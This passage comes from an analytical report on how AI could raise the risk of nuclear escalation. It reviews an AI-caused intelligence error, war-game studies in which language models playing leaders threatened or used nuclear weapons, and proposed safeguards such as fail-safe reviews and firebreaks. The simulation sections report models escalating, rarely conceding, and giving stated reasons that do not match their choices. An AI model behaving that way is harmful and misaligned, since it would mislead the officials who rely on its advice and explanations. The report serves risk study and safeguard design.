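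No missile is in the air, so Blue's leader can wait a day if he can resist the demands for revenge and the fear of another strike. He orders one small nuclear strike on a Red airfield. When Red refuses to back down, Blue's leader has to decide whether to widen the attacks. He instead fires a large volley of conventional missiles deep into Red's territory. According to the study, an enemy whose sensors are badly damaged may interpret even non-nuclear long-range strikes as part of an attack on its nuclear forces.

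Red's leader must then decide within minutes whether to launch everything he has left. The situation resembles the missile warning in the earlier chapters, except that an attack now seems entirely plausible and Red has only radar to rely on. Blue's cyber tool removed Red's other independent source of warning on day 3, while searching for air defences.

### Systems that serve both conventional and nuclear forces

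When conventional and nuclear forces share weapons, sensors or communications, analysts call it entanglement. SIPRI's examples include American early-warning satellites, which detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks; American stealth bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons but are also used for conventional strikes on ships; and Russia's Iskander launchers, which can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. An enemy that attacked any of these to win a conventional battle could also weaken a nuclear force.

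Entanglement long predates military AI, but faster targeting makes it more dangerous because an attacker may hit many shared systems before anyone considers how the other side will interpret the losses. Software that ranks targets by their value in a conventional battle won't account for their nuclear role unless someone includes it in the data or instructions. A human planner can make the same mistake, but one who spends days on a list has more chances to ask a colleague about a particular ground station.

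SIPRI thinks AI is especially likely to make entanglement more dangerous if both the attacker and the target believe that it makes attacks on shared systems more effective. In its example, the target mistakes an AI-assisted cyberattack on a shared space system for an attack on its nuclear deterrent. Explaining the attack afterwards may not help much. Durkalec and colleagues cite war games in which observers had trouble connecting actions in cyberspace with real-world stakes.

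A leader whose command system is under attack could become more or less likely to use nuclear weapons. Durkalec and colleagues suggest that he might use them earlier than planned because he fears losing the ability later. But if he has already lost contact with most of his forces, he may hold back because he doubts that a limited strike would succeed. The danger is probably greatest when he can still send orders but expects to lose that ability soon.

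States also differ in when they say they would use nuclear weapons. According to SIPRI, Russia and the United States reserve the option to use them first in response to a broad range of non-nuclear threats, while China has declared that it would use them only in response to a nuclear attack. If China kept to its policy, it would not do what Red did on day 5. But some of China's opponents doubt the policy, and they would have to decide how to treat Chinese launchers without knowing whether China would follow it.

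### AI-written reports that leaders don't recognise

Shanahan worries that unlabelled output from a language model used for non-nuclear work could end up in a nuclear assessment. This is more serious if the output passes through several reports first, since each reader would see a report from a colleague. A ban on AI in nuclear command would not prevent this, because nobody there would have used any AI.

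Something similar happened in a conventional operation in the spring of 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported it for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. While the United States was at war with Iran, an analyst warned in a report that a Chinese vessel in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, but officials then discovered that a chatbot had misidentified its cargo.

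The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* traces the intelligence to Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026) gives more detail on how the analyst used AI. The table's middle column combines their accounts of CNN's story, and the last column is an assessment of where someone could have found the mistake.

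| Step | What happened | What could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering the evidence | The analyst had secret signals intelligence and public information, including details from the ship's manifest | Unknown, because nobody has published the evidence |
| Interpreting it | A chatbot combined the material and misidentified the cargo | The analyst could have checked the answer against the manifest |
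| Writing the report | The analyst used AI again to put the findings into a standard intelligence format | A reviewer could have compared the report with its sources |
| Distributing it | The report circulated across the military | Readers could have asked how the analyst reached the conclusion |
| Preparing to act | Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off | Commanders could have asked for the original evidence before ordering preparations |
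| Checking again | Officials looked more closely at the report and found the chatbot's mistake | This check caught the error |

It isn't clear who caught the mistake. Report and The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* mention only officials, while The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* adds that there is no information on what checks the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation. This matters because a required check that exposed this error could also catch the next one, whereas the military was lucky if someone just happened to be suspicious.

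It is also uncertain how much of this failure was specific to AI. CNN couldn't find out what the cargo was, so outsiders can't judge how easy it was to misidentify. People have made similar mistakes without AI. In 1993, by the standard account, American officials accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection found none. The case for blaming AI is stronger at the writing step. Software made a false conclusion look like the kind of report officers normally trust. It also meant the analyst didn't have to write out the argument, and doing so might have revealed a gap.

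All the detailed evidence comes from anonymous sources. Four people told CNN about the plan to intercept the ship, and two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. A Pentagon official told The Daily Beast that the department doesn't comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to rigorous verification. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened.

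One source said the report "almost started a war", but the case is better evidence of how far a false AI-written report can travel than of how close the two countries came to war. Boarding the ship could certainly have caused a dangerous confrontation, but a war would also have required China to respond with force and the fighting to spread. None of these accounts mentions a nuclear alert on either side, so as far as anyone has reported, the crisis never reached the first of the Livermore study's five decisions.

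A source told CNN that false AI output had also appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, and intelligence officials said the rapid adoption of AI was putting pressure on analysts to work faster. According to The Indian Express, there is no single set of rules for using these tools. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million military personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, within five months. With that many users, two analysts could ask the same model the same question and get the same wrong answer. A commander who received both reports might think one confirmed the other.

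### Does faster fighting hurry political decisions?

There is a good argument that faster targeting software need not speed up decisions about nuclear weapons. On this view, a president could still take a week to decide even if the software found a thousand targets an hour. Durkalec and colleagues expect that in every major nuclear power, a national leader would have to approve any decision to move, display or use nuclear weapons. They think leaders will deliberate more when they have more time, and will probably have some discussion even when they have very little. Technology alone is unlikely to determine what leaders decide, because they also consider politics, law, morality and their allies, and may be angry or afraid.

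An event from the Cuban Missile Crisis supports this view. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission. American leaders had planned to answer such an attack by bombing the missile site responsible, but President Kennedy decided to wait. The officers' action took minutes, but it did not force him to decide as quickly.

New technology could also make waiting easier. Durkalec and colleagues suggest that precise conventional missiles and cyberattacks might achieve some of the military effects of a limited nuclear strike, which would give a leader another option. An enemy facing missile defences might conclude that a very small nuclear attack would fail, and either give up the idea or, more dangerously, choose a larger attack.

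How well the argument holds for each decision depends on what limits the time available to make it. The table applies the argument to the five decisions in the study. Its entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Decision | What limits the time | Could faster fighting shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bring nuclear weapons into the crisis | Mostly political pressure | Only if leaders feel that they have to respond at once |
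| Use them first in a limited way | The loss of nuclear forces, or approaching defeat | Yes, directly |
| Respond to limited use | Public pressure and fear of another strike | Somewhat |
| Widen the attacks | Failing communications and shrinking forces | Yes |
| Go to all-out war | Missile flight time, if an attack seems to be under way | Hardly, but it could make a false alarm more believable |

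The argument is weakest when conventional fighting is destroying a state's nuclear forces. Red's leader can consult his advisers for as long as he likes, but he loses options as he does. Even so, the four days in the example are almost 200 times as long as an intercontinental missile's half-hour flight. He could use them to call Blue's leader and demand that the attacks on his launchers stop, while a president responding to a missile warning may have no time for such a call.

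Recent wars give some evidence that speed weakens checks on the battlefield. The reports about Israeli targeting in Gaza described officers spending about 20 seconds on each target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that in the Iran war the American military missed a note that one target was a school. The senators' letter cites reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data for a strike in Minab, Iran, which appears to be the same attack.

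*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who instead blame humans for the strike, which killed more than 150. Both accounts can be partly right. Someone has to keep a target database up to date, and old data could mislead a human planner as easily as a program. But when software proposes thousands of targets, reviewers have less time to find a note about any one of them.

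The checks may also have been weak before AI arrived. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times, according to The Decoder, that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades while the military focused on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. A military that adopts faster software because it is short of experienced staff will also be short of people to check the results.

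None of this shows that faster fighting gives presidents or prime ministers less time to decide. SIPRI says that non-nuclear AI "may" shorten the time for decisions, and describes its influence on nuclear escalation as relatively underexplored. The case of the Chinese ship doesn't settle the question either. Officials had time to examine the evidence, partly because ships are slow and a boarding operation takes preparation. But they found the error only when aircraft were already in the air, and published accounts don't establish whether any political leader had approved the operation.

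Extra time also helps only if someone uses it to check the information. A president who spends a week discussing a false report may become more confident in it, especially if his advisers have all read the same one. The available cases can't show how often leaders would question such a report, which is partly why researchers have turned to simulated crises.

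## What do simulated crises run with language models show?

Researchers can describe a nuclear crisis in text and have a language model play a leader or an adviser at each decision. They tell the model which state it leads or advises, what forces each side has and what has happened so far. The model then picks from a fixed list of actions. In some studies a program works out the consequences and adds them to the next prompt, so the crisis continues for many turns. In others the model answers a single question, which researchers repeat many times with small changes.

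Researchers have a record of every choice in a simulated crisis, so they can find the decision at which a model escalated. They can also rerun the crisis with a different model, deadline or wording, which historians can't do with the Cuban Missile Crisis.

### Eight nations over fourteen days

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early crisis simulation run with language models. In each run, one model played all eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the results. Runs began with an invasion, a cyberattack, or a neutral scenario with no conflict yet. Rivera and colleagues ran each scenario ten times with each of five models, for a total of 150 runs.

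Each action had a score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping things as they were, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. A nation's score for the day was the sum of the scores for all its actions that day.

In runs from the neutral start, the average score was 20.9 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 9.8 for GPT-4, 4.8 for Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and 4.4 for Meta's Llama 2. GPT-3.5's average rose from about 10 to 26 over the two weeks. No model's scores fell significantly in any scenario, and in some runs the score rose by more than half in a day, with no pattern the researchers could predict. GPT-3.5 used nuclear weapons about once per simulation, and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training did so about 20 times. That version's stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it." The standard GPT-4 and Claude never used nuclear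 weapons.

The average score is a poor measure of danger because it counts 15 acts of posturing as much as one nuclear attack. GPT-4 committed no violence from the neutral start, yet scored twice as high as Llama 2, which committed about six violent acts per simulation. Counts of violent and nuclear actions are more informative.

Small changes to instructions and settings also greatly reduced escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the neutral scenario with a small model from the French company Mistral. Telling it to write down de-escalation strategies before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent and stopped its nuclear attacks. Lowering its randomness setting cut the score by up to 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

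One small model isn't enough to support that conclusion. Elbaum and Panter also didn't measure whether the nations still achieved their goals when they showed more restraint. If one added instruction can halve escalation, a careless or aggressive one could presumably increase it.

### The King's College London games

All of the models in the 2024 study are now obsolete. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London tested three newer ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two players led opposing nuclear-armed states loosely based on the early Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

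On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The models had 30 options, including eight kinds of concession. They saw descriptions of the options but not the numbers Payne assigned to them, which ranged from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. At nuclear levels, an accident had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of making the action more extreme than the model had chosen.

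The table shows how often each model reached a given level, as a share of the 14 times it played a leader.

| Level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 or higher: nuclear signals | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| 450 or higher: limited nuclear use and above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| 850 or higher: threats against cities and above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| 1,000: all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

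In terms of the five decisions in the Livermore study, the models brought nuclear weapons into the crisis almost automatically, often escalated to the level of limited use, and rarely went to all-out war. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because accidents escalated the less extreme actions it had chosen.

The models rarely backed down. Across all the games, none chose any of the eight concessions. Their mildest move was returning all forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. When one side took an action at any nuclear level, the other reduced its level on the next turn only a quarter of the time. After actions at level 450 or higher, that share fell to 18 per cent in one of Payne's counts and 14 per cent in another.

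The models differed greatly in how far they escalated. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated as far as threatening cities within 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself for 40 turns, neither side went further than announcing that it was considering using nuclear weapons.

GPT-5.2 escalated much more in games with a deadline. It reached level 450 or higher in all eight of those games, but in only one of the six without a deadline. Claude's average level hardly changed. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one test may become aggressive when time is running out.

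The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, the leader was told that losing would end the nation's independence and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects. He reports that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in early rounds of one of these alarming scenarios when the deadline was not enforced. This supports his view, but his list of games without deadlines doesn't include that scenario.

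### What the 95 per cent means

In the King's College study, Payne found that at least one side took an action at 450 or higher at some point in 95 per cent of games, or 20 of the 21. This figure made the study famous, though AI Frontiers reports it as a finding that language models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time".

The figure is much lower as a share of choices. Two players made 658 choices over 329 turns. When Payne tested whether nuclear use deterred the opponent, he counted only 28 choices at 450 or higher that came before the last turn of a game, fewer than one in twenty.

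The 95 per cent may also include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Two of the options above 450 are threats, one to destroy cities (850) and one a final warning (950). Payne notes that strategic threats came before any nuclear use three times. An accident could also have turned a threat at 350 into a limited strike at 450. The models were quick to use nuclear weapons to apply pressure, but the headline overstates how uniform their behaviour was.

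### One decision at a time

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of single decisions. CSIS and Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision systems for the US government, published it in August 2026. The researchers gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios, varying the wording and the country in the leading role to produce 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

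Half of the scenarios are about escalation, with the model advising a nuclear-armed state. It picks one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. There is no correct answer, and the model earns no points for its choice.

The models chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers, and Claude never did. Threats were far more common. Threats and use together made up 8 per cent of answers from ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, and 23 per cent from GLM, another Chinese model. Gemini chose no escalation most often, in 58 per cent of answers, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent, and an average of its answers would not show either result.

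The country named in the scenario affected the models' choices more than the wording did. The models chose a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible raised the rate for only three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues don't call the differences between countries bias, because some may reflect real policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

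A model often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asked only once could not tell from that answer that the next might be different.

The results of the benchmark and Payne's games are closer than their headline figures suggest, because each game gives a model many chances to escalate. If a model used nuclear weapons on 2 per cent of its turns, it would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). That is still well below the rates in Payne's table, so the number of turns explains only part of the gap. The rules of the game probably explain some of the rest.

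### Do the scenarios invite escalation?

In Payne's games, a side won by gaining enough territory, and on each turn the side with the more extreme action generally gained some. Both sides lost to mutual destruction only if both chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. A model that chose it alone could therefore win, although a real opponent would probably retaliate. Several of the stories also warned that backing down would lead to disaster, such as the loss of allies. Given these rules and warnings, it isn't very surprising that the models made no concessions.

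The rules can't fully explain the results, since GPT-5.2 stayed restrained for 40 turns under the same rules. But because of those rules, the games are better evidence of differences between models than of how often any model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows how much a scenario can affect the result. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed state on the last move of a board game. Touchent told the models that the state's leaders expected to win, that a nuclear launch would win immediately and that the opponent couldn't retaliate. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in all 90 of its runs in English, even when its side was going to win anyway. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, which also included GPT-5.2, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers.

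Changing the language also changed the advice of some models. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was winning anyway, it recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Most models from other companies recommended a launch nearly every time in every language. Testing only in English could therefore give the wrong idea of the advice a Japanese-speaking user would get.

The benchmark is less likely to prompt escalation, but models can't ask for more information, consult an ally or send a private message, all of which matter in a real crisis. When a warning is doubtful, asking for more information may be an adviser's best answer. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options and propose something else, the models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all topics, models made 40 such proposals, only one of which included anything nuclear.

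### Would people have done better?

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use in his games remarkably high by historical standards, but any game is hard to compare with history because real leaders know that people will die if they choose wrongly. Human players don't face that consequence either, and they too sometimes use nuclear weapons, as in the war games by Schneider and colleagues in which players could attack an opponent's nuclear command system.

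*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compares how human experts and language models played the same war game between the United States and China. The game had two moves, 21 possible actions and no nuclear weapons. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest.

How aggressive the models were depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion between the players or simply asked what a team would do. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange between players, and the models couldn't reproduce the effects of a player's background and preferences. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use models in place of a group of advisers, because one purpose of such a group is to have someone disagree.

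The study's results varied with the model and the set-up, so Payne overstates them in saying that it found models significantly more aggressive than people. The game had no nuclear options, so the study also can't show whether human experts would have crossed the nuclear threshold less often than Payne's models did.

### Do the models' reasons explain their choices?

Payne's games produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, and their design gives some support for reading it as a record of why the models acted. Each model wrote its assessment and forecast before it chose an action, and the program fed both back to it, so they could affect the choice. Claude's explanations also matched its behaviour at the top of the scale. It described threats against cities as a way to show resolve without using strategic weapons, and it never went further than such threats.

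In other games, the stated reasons didn't match the choices. When there was no deadline, GPT-5.2 often described its losing position accurately and then did little about it. In one of the games that ended in all-out war, it called its planned strikes "strictly limited" just before an accident turned them into an attack on cities.

Touchent found that Claude recommended a launch in 1 of the 13 runs where its English answers contained moral words such as "civilians", compared with 11 of the 17 where they didn't. This doesn't prove that moral reasoning prevented launches, because the model produced the words and the decision together.

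In another test, which comes closer to showing a cause, he gave Claude the same English prompt but told it to reason in either English or Japanese. It launched in 93 per cent of runs with English reasoning and 37 per cent with Japanese, so the reasoning text, or at least its language, affects the choice. The test doesn't show that the reasons a model gives are the ones that determined its choice. An officer who checks a recommendation by reading its explanation may therefore not learn what produced it.

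### Does it matter if no leader would use a model this way?

AI Frontiers objects that the King's College study tests a role no leader would give to AI, and would prefer researchers to study arms races, misjudgement and weapons that shorten decision time. Payne agrees that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. The objection is a good reason not to treat his results as a forecast of nuclear war.

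This objection is weaker when the results are used to judge the advice models give. According to Elbaum and Panter, the US government already uses language models to plan for scenarios and suggest courses of action, and the benchmark tests something close to that job. If staff used a model that proposed nuclear threats in a fifth of its answers, the idea would probably reach leaders more often than with a model that proposed them in a twelfth, and that could affect decisions that leaders still made themselves.

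Staff would add their own instructions and classified documents, and perhaps ask for several options instead of one, rather than give a bare model a multiple-choice question. Jensen and colleagues say that any such system needs its own tests. Models also change quickly, so the results are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how the next model will behave.

### Which entries the results can fill

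The table applies the results to the kind of step-by-step assessment that the first chapter described.

| Entry | What the simulations offer | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting options | Some models suggest nuclear threats far more often than others, and many change their answer when asked again | How the systems that staff actually use behave |
| Forecasting the opponent | Errors that lean in one direction | Accuracy against human leaders |
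| Effect of time pressure | A deadline may make some models more aggressive | The effect of having minutes rather than turns |
| Judging a missile warning | Almost nothing, because the models got no sensor data | Whether a model would spot a false alarm |
| Catching bad advice | Nothing, because no person reviewed the choices | How often staff or leaders would reject it, given automation bias |
| Chance that a leader orders a launch | Nothing usable | The whole entry |

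When forecasting their opponents' moves, GPT-5.2 tended to expect less aggression than the opponents showed, and Gemini tended to expect more. An adviser that underestimates aggression could leave a leader unprepared for an attack, while one that overestimates it could encourage a leader to strike first. The size of these errors is hard to interpret on Payne's scale, because a gap of 100 points can separate a diplomatic protest from all-out conventional war in one place and two kinds of nuclear threat in another.

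One of Payne's scenarios comes close to testing an inadvertent launch. Each leader was told that the other was about to launch a massive nuclear strike and that hesitation meant destruction. In one game, Claude pointed out that the intelligence had significant gaps and began by returning its forces to their starting positions. In another, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn, although its opponent had used nuclear weapons by then. Two games can't establish how either model handles a false warning, but they suggest that models could differ greatly at this step.

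Payne's rates are unsuitable for the last entry in the table, for which Barrett and colleagues had no evidence either. Payne measured how often models escalated in a game that rewarded escalation, which is very weak evidence of what a president would do after an ambiguous alarm.

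## How can the analysis guide safeguards, and what does it miss?

Nobody can calculate the total risk of a mistaken launch without knowing how often a leader would order one. Governments can still make rules for the steps before that decision, and several groups have proposed some. One proposal would require governments to prove that the risk is below a fixed number, and others call for reviews, tests, or blocks on what AI can do.

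### A ceiling on the yearly chance of a launch

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want nuclear-armed states, starting with the United States and China, to agree on a maximum acceptable risk of accidental launch, for example less than 1 in 10,000,000 a year. They use "accidental" loosely, since their main case is a false warning that leads to a deliberate launch order.

The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power in the United States. Regulators used to tell operators which safety features to install, without working out how likely each kind of accident was. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study began to estimate those likelihoods, using fault trees and event trees. An event tree starts with one fault and follows it forwards. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a target of less than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a large release of radioactive material per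 year of reactor operation.

This kind of rule specifies the result but not the method. The commission compares it to telling a skydiver that the parachute must open above 5,000 feet, by ripcord or automatic device. A nuclear-armed state could use any combination of people, ordinary software and AI, as long as the calculated risk stayed below the ceiling. Saltini and Pan prefer this to requiring a human in the loop, because a state can meet that requirement and still run a high risk.

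In one example, an AI system hallucinates threat data. Other systems may correct the data, or operators may check it against the original source. If both checks fail, staff start drafting strike recommendations. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Event | Chance | Expected number a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI system reports an attack that isn't happening | Once a year | 1 |
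| Other systems fail to correct it | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Operators fail to catch it | 1 in 1,000 | 0.000001 |
| Leader orders a launch | 1 in 10 | 0.0000001 |

The result equals the ceiling of 1 in 10,000,000, which leaves no room for any other cause of a mistaken launch. The calculation also assumes that the two checks fail independently. Suppose that in one case out of ten, whatever fooled the other systems also corrupted the operators' data. The operators would then miss about one error in ten instead of one in 1,000, and the risk would be about a hundred times the ceiling. Better training would hardly help, because the operators would have no correct data to compare the report with.

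### Could anyone show that a system meets the ceiling?

Experience alone could never show that a state's rate of mistaken launches is below the ceiling of 1 in 10 million a year. Going n trials without a failure puts the failure rate below about 3/n, so the state would need 30 million years without a mistaken launch. The ceiling is also far below existing estimates, since even the lowest value in the 2013 model's main range, 0.0002 a year, is 2,000 times as high.

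Proponents can reply that engineers also estimate reactor risk without waiting a million years for accidents. They count how often pumps and valves fail, then combine the rates. Each check in the table has to work 999 times in 1,000, and demonstrating that takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Testers can run that many trials on software, at least for the kinds of false data they think of. Testing operators is much harder because it would take 3,000 drills that felt like real warnings, and no realistic trial of the leader's decision is possible.

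Saltini and Pan accept much of this. They say that these techniques do not capture human error, organisations and safety culture well, and that reactor regulators therefore still require layers of protection that are unlikely to fail together. They would keep such layers in nuclear command too. They also accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think trying would still be worthwhile, because it would show that promises of human control are inadequate.

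The reactor record gives another reason for caution. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima both released large amounts of radioactive material. That is about one such accident per 10,000 reactor-years, a hundred times the American target. Neither plant was American, so the record doesn't show that American reactors miss the target. But at Fukushima one tsunami flooded most of the backup generators, and a calculation that treated them as independent would have made the plant look much safer than it was.

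A government that wanted a particular AI system could also choose inputs that favored it. If its analysts assumed that a leader would act on one in 100 false warnings instead of one in ten, the checks could miss ten times as many false warnings and the estimated total risk would still be acceptable.

Saltini and Pan's broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, looks easier to test than the ceiling. An analyst could compare the same steps with and without AI. If the leader is equally likely to act on a false warning in both cases, that unknown cancels out:

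risk with AI ÷ risk without AI = (false alarms with AI × share missed with AI) ÷ (false alarms without AI × share missed without AI)

Suppose an AI system halves the number of false alarms, but operators trust it and miss three times as large a share of those that remain. The risk is then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times what it was. This result holds however likely the leader is to launch, unless AI also makes leaders readier to believe a warning. The comparison also needs a fair estimate of how the old system performed, which drills could partly provide.

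### Reviews, questions and tests

In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams calls for every nuclear-armed country to carry out fail-safe reviews that account for AI. A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic examination of how well nuclear and related systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent and unauthorised use.

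Williams thinks AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that governments can adequately test their technology. She adds that developers of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A review team would therefore need both kinds of expert and would have to examine intelligence, targeting and cyber operations as well as nuclear command.

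*Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction* (Bianco and Paul, 2024) proposes a framework that a government could start on sooner. Written for the European Leadership Network, the framework has two parts, neither of which requires negotiation with another country. The first is a set of guardrails for a state to adopt, such as technology assessments, training, good practices and public pledges. The second is a self-assessment checklist of open-ended questions, intended for states that are less willing to adopt guardrails.

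The framework covers AI together with drones, cyberattacks, deepfakes, anti-satellite weapons and quantum technologies, because one can make another more dangerous. For example, a deepfake might seem to confirm false data that hackers had planted in a warning system. Bianco and Paul also warn that staff who rely on software may lose the skill to work without it. A reviewer could ask whether the officers on duty can assess an alarm with the AI switched off, then run a drill to check, because a written answer alone would prove little.

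The Federation of American Scientists assigns the work to particular American offices. The Pentagon's policy and nuclear offices, Strategic Command, the research agency DARPA and the agency responsible for warheads would write a common framework for assessing AI risks. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it. The tests would cover three things:

- how often a model makes things up, using data like those it would handle in service;
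- how well operators supervise it when they are tired, distracted or under pressure;
- how the model and its operators respond to simulated attacks on the software.

Testing tired operators would produce some of the evidence missing from the calculations above. Experiments on automation bias have mostly used volunteers and simple tasks, while these tests would use the real system and the people who run it. The federation also wants DARPA and the chief AI office to join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves military requirements for nuclear weapons, so that officials hear about AI risks before they commit to a design. Under the plan, Strategic Command would help judge systems it wants to use, a weakness that an independent fail-safe review could offset.

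### Firebreaks and agreements between states

In September 2026 the Arms Control Association proposed technical talks between nuclear-armed states on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. It also called for regular reports from military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations and independent audits of their practices.

The association is developing more specific options with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network. According to the network's *Firebreaks*, the partners plan to draw up a list of possible policies, test them in tabletop exercises set in the United States, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the policies would work there.

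A firebreak will work better the more easily software can recognise the forbidden action. Engineers could block a planning assistant from sending anything over the network that carries launch orders, and testers could try to get past the block. Blocking a conventional attack that an enemy would take for a nuclear one is much harder, because the software would need data on which ground stations and satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, which the attacker itself may not have.

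Experts from the United States and China have suggested a partial answer. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would ban autonomous attacks on those systems and set up a military hotline for AI incidents. The hotline might be the most useful of these measures after software has gone wrong, because a government could quickly say that it had not ordered the attack, though the other side would still have to decide whether to believe it.

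Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words for different amounts of automation. Su and colleagues at SIPRI found a similar problem with the term NC3. In China it refers mainly to the software used for command and control, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for monitoring the situation. A promise to keep AI out of NC3 could therefore cover warning sensors under the American definition but not the Chinese one.

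Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states start by naming the specific AI features they find destabilising. The states could then work out what human oversight means for each nuclear function, and support that oversight with safety standards, reliability tests and oversight bodies. This fits step-by-step analysis because a promise about one function is easier to test than one about nuclear weapons in general.

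The table shows what evidence each proposal could produce. Most entries are inferences, because the proposals give more detail on what states should do than on how they would prove they had done it.

| Proposal | Steps covered | Possible evidence of compliance | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical ceiling | All steps that could lead to a launch | A risk calculation, with test results for each check | Analysts with access to the secret inputs |
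| Fail-safe reviews | Nuclear steps and the work that feeds into them | A finished review and a record of repairs | Cleared reviewers; perhaps legislators |
| Guardrails and questions | Mainly warning, decision support and the decision | Training records, drills and public pledges | Mostly the state itself |
| US risk framework | Warhead care, warning and decision support | Test results before AI enters service | Pentagon offices and the Nuclear Weapons Council |
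| Firebreaks and audits | Steps where AI could take an escalatory action | Failed attempts to get past the block; regular reports | Independent auditors |
| SIPRI's options | Functions that states agree to name | Published standards and exchanges of information | Other states, to a limited extent |

Other states could verify very little of this. Detailed test results would reveal which false signals a model accepts, so no government is likely to share them with an enemy. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these have no means of enforcement or verification. It treats them as confidence-building measures, which can make rivals more transparent to each other without binding them. For now, the proposals are more useful for helping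 a government find its own mistakes than for reassuring its opponents.

### Errors that pass between steps

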